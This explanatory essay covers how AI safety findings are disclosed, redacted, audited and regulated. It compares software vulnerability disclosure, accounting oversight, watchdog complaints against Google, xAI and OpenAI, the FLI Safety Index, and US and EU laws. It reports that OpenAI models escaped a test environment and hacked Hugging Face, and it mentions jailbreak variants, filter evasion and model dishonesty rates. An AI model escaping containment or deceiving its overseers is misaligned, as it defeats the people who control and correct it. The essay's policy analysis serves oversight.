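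In June 2026 the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to overhaul its inspections and revise a new standard on quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). A 12-member Inspections Modernization Council followed in July. In August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). By October it had updated its rule-making agenda after its first public consultation on it. The 12-month rule is in the statute, so only Congress can remove it. But the board decides what counts as a satisfactory repair, so a lenient board could keep nearly everything secret without breaking the law.

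| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from 2027 | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public early on | Vendor, product and dates | Fingerprint, later the severity | Firm's name and faults in individual audits |
| Withheld | The flaw | The project and the flaw | Quality-control criticisms; clients' names |
| Time limit | 90 days | 30 or 45 days | 12 months |
| If the fault is repaired in time | Details 30 days after the fix | Full details generally 30 days after the fix | Criticisms stay secret |
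| If it isn't | Details at the deadline | Details at the deadline, with exceptions | Criticisms published after the board's decision and any SEC review |

The two fields differ most in the fourth row. If a software vendor repairs a flaw, the details stay secret only briefly before everyone can study them, while an accounting firm that makes a repair has its flaw kept secret permanently. Permanent secrecy rewards repair more generously, but other firms can't learn from the mistake, and the public can't judge whether the board accepted a poor repair.

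### Which AI findings suit a time limit

A time limit works well when somebody can repair the fault and the repair makes the secret harmless. Weak safeguards nearly meet these conditions when the developer hosts the model and can change the filters for every user at once. For example, the prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol should have refused in SecureBio's test could become public some weeks after a repair.

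Jailbreaks are harder to fix completely than ordinary software flaws, though. A developer may block one wording but leave close variants working, so someone has to retest before publication. The same prompt may also work on a competitor's model whose developer hasn't heard about it, much as a flaw in Dolby's software also affected other companies' phones. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued for a process, modelled on coordinated disclosure, for developers to tell one another about significant risks and remedies.

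A 90-day deadline doesn't suit dangerous knowledge in a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the copies. If such a model gives a novice real help with a virus, the deadline would only delay giving attackers the successful prompts by three months. Publishing the model's name and the verdict immediately can still help, since companies that host the model can add filters and its maker can change the next version. The most important date is the release of the weights, after which an evaluator can only warn people rather than give the developer a chance to act.

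Even on a hosted model, fixing the flaw doesn't make every part of a finding safe to publish. A working laboratory protocol in a transcript is just as dangerous after the developer fixes the filter that let it through. The evaluator could set a date for disclosing that the filter failed and how often, but keep the transcript secret indefinitely.

A time limit suits trade secrets better than information about weapons. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research will lose much of their value once competitors have found the same methods, so a contract could require the redacted passages to be published after a year or two. If the evaluator posted a fingerprint of the full text alongside the redacted report, readers could later confirm that nobody had rewritten it. The evaluator could also publish test questions after retiring the test, since they would no longer need to be kept out of training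 data, but questions about weapons may still be hazardous then.

The accounting rule would fit faults in a developer's procedures, such as gaps in how it monitors its own AI agents, but 12 months is too long. Anthropic released one version of its Fable model in September 2026 and the next in November. A developer with a year to fix its procedures could train and release several models while the faults remained.

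The effect of a deadline depends on who has the right to publish when it passes. Vendors cannot veto Project Zero's reports, but Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, so a deadline would have bound nobody there. An evaluator working inside a developer has to secure a publication date, and the right to publish on that date, before it sees anything the developer might want to keep secret.

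## Naming developers for safety documents they did not publish

A publication deadline is useful only when someone has tested a model and recorded the results. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer ran a weapons test. Critics can still name the developer for a missing test, a late document or a broken promise. Readers can check such a complaint using the text of the promise, the release date and the developer's website, without knowing anything about weapons. The complaint also gives an attacker almost no useful information.

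### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. At the summit, Google had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in the assessment.

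The campaign group PauseAI gave a timeline of Google's disclosures about a Gemini model in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". Six days later, Google said it had tested the model internally but did not answer direct questions about whether Britain's AISI had taken part. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, which did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, it added a reference to external testers without naming them. It published a longer report in late June.

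On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the politicians wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. *TIME* reported that AISI had no access before deployment. Both statements can be true if AISI tested the model after the public had it.

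The complaint about outside testers is stronger than the one about the late model card. The commitment to assess risks before release sets no date for a card, and PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of that commitment. But Google had promised to explain the role of governments, and PauseAI found no such explanation in any of the reports published up to June. Five months after the release, Google confirmed in its reply to the letter that AISI was involved.

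The criticism therefore probably got some information out of Google, but nothing suggests that Google did more testing or changed the model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar dispute the following year, drawing on records from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In February 2026 Google updated its "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's own framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which suggests that the updated mode had been running on a new model.

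### Grok 4

Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025 without a system card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, wrote that Google and OpenAI also had problems but at least did some safety testing before deployment and documented it, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* pointed out that outsiders could not tell who was right. Marks had inferred from the lack of a published document that xAI had not done the tests, and Hendrycks gave no results that anyone could check.

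xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release. The company also published a fuller risk framework that month, to replace a February draft that Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders. The framework included a numerical limit. To be deployed, a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers never intended and does enormous harm.

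A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that had a 71.9% dishonesty rate on MASK, above the framework's limit. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. MASK may be a poor measure of danger, but because xAI had published a numerical limit, outsiders could see that it had made an exception, whereas in July they had nothing to compare its conduct with.

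xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published on 7 April 2026, covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation. Critics may deserve some credit for this, but by then xAI also had a legal duty. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, declares that it complies with California's transparency law, SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026.

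### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks its promises can now also be breaking the law. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of such violations more than once.

The dispute in February 2026 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating called for safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that this model could not. But it said it had no definitive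 test of that ability and relied on proxies. An outsider therefore had to interpret a disputed clause and then take OpenAI's word on whether it applied.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, reportedly working by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about whether the models had reached its "critical" level, but promised a technical report. The hack doesn't settle the February dispute, which was about an earlier model, and Johnston conceded that the definition of "critical" left room for argument.

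The accusation in September was much easier to check. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations, each of which could cost up to $1 million.

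OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for hacking, but that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger the July hack had just illustrated. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. If so, it could end much of the dispute by releasing twelve numbers, one for each category and model, without helping attackers.

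The California attorney general's office would not say in February whether it was investigating. It sued OpenAI in November under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own policies, and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The watchdog had raised the issue of unkept policies months earlier, but the office sued only after an attack had occurred.

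### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, regularly names companies. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose of the first edition of its index was "not to shame anybody", according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting *IEEE Spectrum*. The institute now says it wants to create "reputational pressure".

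The fourth edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment, including tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release;
- current harms, including scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy and military use;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of very advanced AI;
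- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing, including incident reports and positions on legislation.

The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts volunteered to grade the results: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. They graded each area and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute published the graders' names and the average grades but kept individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the graders disagreed.

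| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | No |
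| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | No |

Nobody scored above D+ on existential safety. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing was the highest grade in any area.

Some of the movement between editions is too small to mean much. A C+ is worth 2.3 on the index's scale, and OpenAI fell to a C with a score of 2.28. If all seven reviewers graded every area and the six areas count equally, a single reviewer could have saved the C+ by raising OpenAI's grade by 0.3 in three areas:

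3 × 0.3 ÷ (7 × 6) ≈ 0.02

The institute also added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, so the latest grades don't measure quite the same things as the December ones.

### Whether the index changed anything

Meta's rise from an F to a D+ is the best candidate for an effect of the index on company policy. The 2026 edition praises Meta for a more detailed safety framework, but the institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. According to Nolan, the EU has required such policies since August 2025, the month xAI published its fuller framework. Because the law and the index both encouraged these changes, the grades can't show which one led Meta to improve its framework.

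Answers to the survey are better evidence, because only the institute asks for them. Three of seven companies, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, replied in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight companies took part in the December edition. In 2026, five of nine did. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered in 2026 after declining in July 2025, while xAI stopped answering. The index probably gave the three companies that changed course a reason to answer, since answering the survey is one of its 37 indicators.

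In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may be right, but he runs the institute and gave no example. The graders care a great deal about pledges to pause unilaterally if models approach certain danger limits, yet the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped theirs.

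### Whether the grades measure danger

The main objection to the index is that it rewards paperwork. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks, and most of the others concern policies, disclosures and procedures. A company with a weak model and no documents may also endanger fewer people than one with a powerful model and excellent documents. Anthropic has the top grade, and the 2026 edition opens with the ability of its Mythos model to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

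OpenAI is an awkward case for the index because the graders ranked it first for risk assessment in early July, and later that month it disclosed the Hugging Face hack. But the graders had given it only a C+, and the index had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before, rather than after, using them widely. Readers could tell from the public record roughly where the weakness was, but not that an attack was close.

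Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models are free to download, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. Axios adds that the institute has long advocated strong action against catastrophic risk and that several graders share its concerns. Mistral's point could explain a low grade for safeguards, but it hardly explains the lack of a published safety framework, since Mistral can write one before it releases a model's weights.

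Defenders of this kind of naming can reply that missing evidence is itself a finding. Developers can almost always summarise reassuring results safely, so unexplained silence gives buyers and legislators some reason to worry and good grounds for demanding an explanation. It is still weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally while it was publishing nothing.

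More seriously, naming companies for broken promises gives them a reason to promise less. The Midas Project could count missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had written tiers into its framework. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 instead of using its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, and this thinner document attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor who checked Anthropic against it would probably find the company compliant. The index partly avoids this problem because its graders apply their own standards and can fail a company that has promised nothing.

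### Repairing an error rate and a grade

After Gender Shades, IBM knew which faces its product got wrong and released a new version 66 days after the private notice. Researchers then ran the same portraits through the new version and measured how much had changed. A developer can correct a missing safety document even faster, since it only has to publish one, but the document will still be late. The Gemini and Grok cards both appeared within about six weeks of the models' release.

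A low grade on the index gives a company much less direction. Each grade combines several indicators that reviewers weight differently, so Meta can't work out how much a better whistleblower policy would raise its grade. Some improvements require no change to a company's models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks criterion by criterion and calculated that a company matching the best competitor on each one would score 54% overall. For risk governance it would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. A developer could therefore raise its marks a long way by copying commitments that its rivals have already written down.

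Companies have no example of existential safety good enough to copy, and none can fix its grade by hiring more engineers for two months, as it might fix an error rate. A company can also become safer without getting a better grade. If Alibaba, which has an F for risk assessment, thoroughly tested whether its next model could help with biological weapons and kept even the existence of the tests secret, the graders would have no reason to raise its mark.

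## What the laws make public and what only regulators see

The AI Safety Index can grade only what companies publish or disclose in its survey. A law can compel a developer to publish a document or give it to a regulator in confidence. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety documents, with redactions allowed, and to report serious incidents to the state in confidence. In the European Union (EU), developers give the regulator their full safety documents and publish summaries at most.

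The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

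| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Summary of training data; safety summaries where necessary |
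| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain a redaction | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | The same | None stated |
| Who receives the full text | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically | The auditor | The EU's AI Office |
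| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. A company that wanted to hide something embarrassing might decide that paying the California fine was worth it.

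### Redactions in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was late and didn't mention outside testing, would probably have violated the law. Google could have argued that its "experimental" release didn't count, because the law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but that argument would have been hard to defend for a product open to the public.

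The developer may redact only what is "necessary" to protect one of the interests in the table or to comply with another law, and avoiding embarrassment is not one of those interests. As written, this rule is much stricter than METR's terms for its November assessment of Anthropic, which let the company remove any non-public information.

The developer must also describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version. For example, a developer might write that it removed two paragraphs on a filter's weaknesses because attackers could exploit them. Readers could then tell a security redaction from a commercial one. But the developer need only explain as much as the reason for secrecy permits, and it judges for itself how much that is.

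The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years but need not send it to the state, so no official routinely checks redactions against the developer's stated reasons. The attorney general could demand the text in an investigation, but would first need some cause for suspicion.

### Incident reports that nobody can request

California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential documents. Large developers send it summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their own models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

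The California Legislature exempted both from the state's public-records law because, it said, disclosure might endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed security hole. But the exemption covers the whole report, including the developer's name and the date, and it doesn't lapse once the hole is fixed.

From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few companies that, if only one incident occurs in a year, the office may be unable to describe it in enough detail to help other companies without identifying the developer.

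There may be few incident reports to summarise. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory report. SB 53 counts an escape as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if harm results from a catastrophic risk. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's test was not designed to elicit deception, but the developer is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported.

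The public knows about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it. The outside investigation also took place on OpenAI's terms. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at its offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

### New York's power to require more

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) copies California's definition of a critical incident, its grounds for redaction and its duty to explain redactions. The state will exempt incident reports from records requests and produce an anonymised annual report starting in 2028.

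The main difference between New York and California is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules. It may require further reporting or publication where this would help safety and transparency, and the act mentions information released after an incident and copies of frameworks sent to the office. The office could require a developer to describe a vulnerability publicly some weeks after fixing it, as is the practice in software security. California would need a new law to do this. The New York office will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so outsiders can at least see which ones have not.

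In California and New York, the office that holds the incident reports is not the one that sues over the incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the attorney general, who alone can seek penalties, but it doesn't have to. New York's office must "consider" sending them to the attorney general. Illinois requires developers to report incidents directly to its attorney general as well as to its emergency agency.

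### What the public will see of an Illinois audit

California considered compulsory audits and dropped them. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, but only from 2030, so that the young auditing industry had time to grow. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois became the first state to pass such a requirement.

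Starting in 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main duties;
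- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls;
- the names of the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the method and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". The grounds for redaction are the same as for its other documents, so the public should see nearly all of the verdict, the auditors' names and the outline of the method. A finding that the developer "has not substantially complied", for example, is very unlikely to qualify as a trade secret.

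Whether deviations become public is harder to predict. Suppose Corvane, the invented chatbot company, promised to test every model for help with viruses before release. The auditor finds that Corvane skipped the test for one model, and that a filter on another was off for a month and is still easy to get round. Corvane would struggle to justify hiding the skipped test, since knowing about it would barely help an attacker. It could properly remove the description of how to get round the filter. It might also try to remove the fact that the filter had been off, but that would be much harder to defend once the filter was running again.

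Illinois law lets the attorney general and the emergency agency request access to the report, but they too receive it "with redactions". The law also exempts any unredacted copy they obtain from records requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes get one, perhaps through an investigation. Only the developer and the auditor are certain to have the full text.

The auditor has no duty to confirm that the developer's summary is fair or to say whether the redactions affect the conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded assessments. Developers may also bind auditors to confidentiality and restrict note-taking and copying, so an auditor who thought the summary misleading might be unable to say so publicly. The penalty developers face for materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks offers some protection.

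Audits could make developers more honest about redactions over time. The auditor must have the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and checks compliance with the rule on redactions among other duties. An auditor in 2029 could therefore examine what the developer removed from the 2028 audit report and list an unjustified cut as a deviation. No other law in the table has an outsider routinely check redactions against their grounds.

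The audit tests whether the developer complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model's knowledge of weapons, so a developer that promised little in its framework could pass easily. After Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns, legislators clarified what the audit contains and how proprietary information is protected, according to the Illinois radio station Rewind 93.5.

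### Europe's full report to the regulator

The EU's strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and developers that don't sign it must show compliance another way.

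Signatories promise to give their full safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also requires evaluations by qualified independent outsiders, and the AI Office sees their reports too. The code allows exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

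The public gets much less information than regulators do. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require them to explain what they removed. The act guarantees the public a summary of the content used for training, but this is more useful to copyright holders than to people concerned about weapons.

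The EU's arrangement has a clear advantage for weapons tests, because specialists at the AI Office can read evidence that would be dangerous to publish, while Californian officials may never see the equivalent passages. But the public in California can see that a passage is missing and read a reason for it, whereas the public in Europe may not know the passage existed.

These strengths can be combined. Illinois could give its attorney general the full audit report under the confidentiality rules that already cover incident reports, and the EU could require a public explanation of each redaction. Neither change would make hazardous details public. Developers would object, with some reason, that each extra copy of a trade secret increases the risk of a leak.

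### Two proposals in Washington

Federal law could replace much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the main bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bill would set requirements for two tiers of developers. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check every year that they follow it. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill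 defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Redactions would need a justification, as in the states. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could set standards for those justifications, and merely citing "trade secrets" might no longer be enough. Assessment reports would go to the federal regulator through a secure channel, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them too.

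The bill also gives assessors a reason to record problems in reports that the public may never read. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had verified proved inadequately protected. The assessor could keep the licence by showing that its report had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. An assessor who softened a confidential report to please a client would lose that defence.

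The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. It includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would very likely count.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

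These differences affect how much readers can trust a redacted report. A licensed assessor could lose its licence if its hidden evidence turns out not to support its verdict. Without licences, readers have to rely on an evaluator's reputation, which is hard to judge when the evidence is secret. The draft's court requirement could help inform the public, because a lawsuit normally names the company and sets out the government's case, even if a judge seals the technical exhibits. An agency order can be much less visible. But the government would have to prove imminent danger in court, so most worrying findings would never get there.

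A federal law might also end the publication of Illinois audits without expressly overriding state law. Illinois lets developers comply by following a federal law that its emergency agency has designated as substantially equivalent. The federal law must require comparable independent audits, but the provision contains nothing about publishing them. If the agency accepted a law that kept audits confidential, developers could meet the Illinois requirement without a public report.

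### Who settles a disputed redaction

A reader who suspects that a developer has labelled bad news a trade secret can't appeal under any of the three state laws. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and usually has the same redacted copy as the reader.

An auditor and a company that disagree about what to publish could go to arbitration. A neutral arbitrator who knows the subject could read the disputed passage in private and decide within days whether there is a legitimate ground for withholding it, without putting the passage on a court file. Arbitration would also give the auditor more bargaining power, because a company that can lose a ruling has less reason to ask for cuts it can't defend.

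The weakness of arbitration is that someone who knows what the removed passage says has to start it. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may not challenge a questionable cut, and readers who object can't describe what was removed. Letting a regulator start arbitration would help if the regulator had the full text.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US accounting board. This nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Such a body could inspect a sample of redactions every year and report how many were unjustified, without revealing the passages. But copying the accounting board too closely would add more secrecy, because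 the board never publishes criticism of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

Their four "assurance levels" would let readers such as buyers judge how far to trust an audit's verdict even when the evidence stays secret, and knowing the level would not help an attacker. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

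### How a regulator can act on evidence it keeps secret

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC did not need a new AI law to do this, because it already has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

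A deception case compares a company's public statements with its private records. Suppose Corvane's website states that a filter checks every conversation for help with weapons, but an internal log shows that the filter was off in March. The FTC could file a complaint that names Corvane, quotes the promise and gives the dates. The judge and Corvane's lawyers could examine the log under a confidentiality order. The public would learn the firm's name and the verdict, but the hazardous prompts that got through would never have to be published.

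Regulators can check a company's public claim against its internal documents only if the claim is specific enough to be false. The state laws help them do this, whether or not the public reads the published frameworks, because each framework is a set of statements that an investigator can later check.

The FTC has made no public finding against either company. Documents it obtains by compulsion are exempt from records requests, and if it closes an investigation quietly, the public may never learn what they contained. Regulators can also struggle to get documents, as California's attorney general complained in the lawsuit against OpenAI. They can ask a court to enforce their demands, but that takes time.

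By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and attacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

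The AI Act gives the Commission more direct tools than the FTC has. The Commission can demand documents and fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. It must also protect trade secrets and security-sensitive information, so it could order a dangerous model off the market without publishing the transcripts it based the decision on.

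It is unclear whether these powers cover the incidents. The act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission could learn of a serious failure and have no power under the act to punish it.

### If the regulator does nothing

If only the regulator knows about a finding, outsiders can't complain when it fails to act. The regulator may be short of staff, reluctant to offend an industry it depends on for information, or under orders from its political superiors to wait. This is a real risk in the United States, where the administration reportedly told the government's testing centre to stop publishing reports on leading models. The FRONTIER Act would put its new regulator in the same department as that centre.

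Giving legislators access is one safeguard. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, and the FTC's confidentiality rules don't prevent it from giving documents to Congress. A legislator who reads a report can ask why nothing has happened without revealing its contents. But California doesn't require the two offices to send reports, and an office captured by the industry it regulates is the least likely to do so. A duty to tell a committee about every report still unresolved after, say, 90 days would be harder to evade.

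Courts can check a claim of secrecy only when the law leaves them a question to decide. In the lawsuit over the White House's framework for AI testing, a judge can read the withheld pages privately and rule on whether an exemption applies. A journalist who sued for a California incident report would have a much weaker case, because the statute exempts all such reports. The judge would mainly have to decide whether the document was an incident report, even if its contents were harmless.

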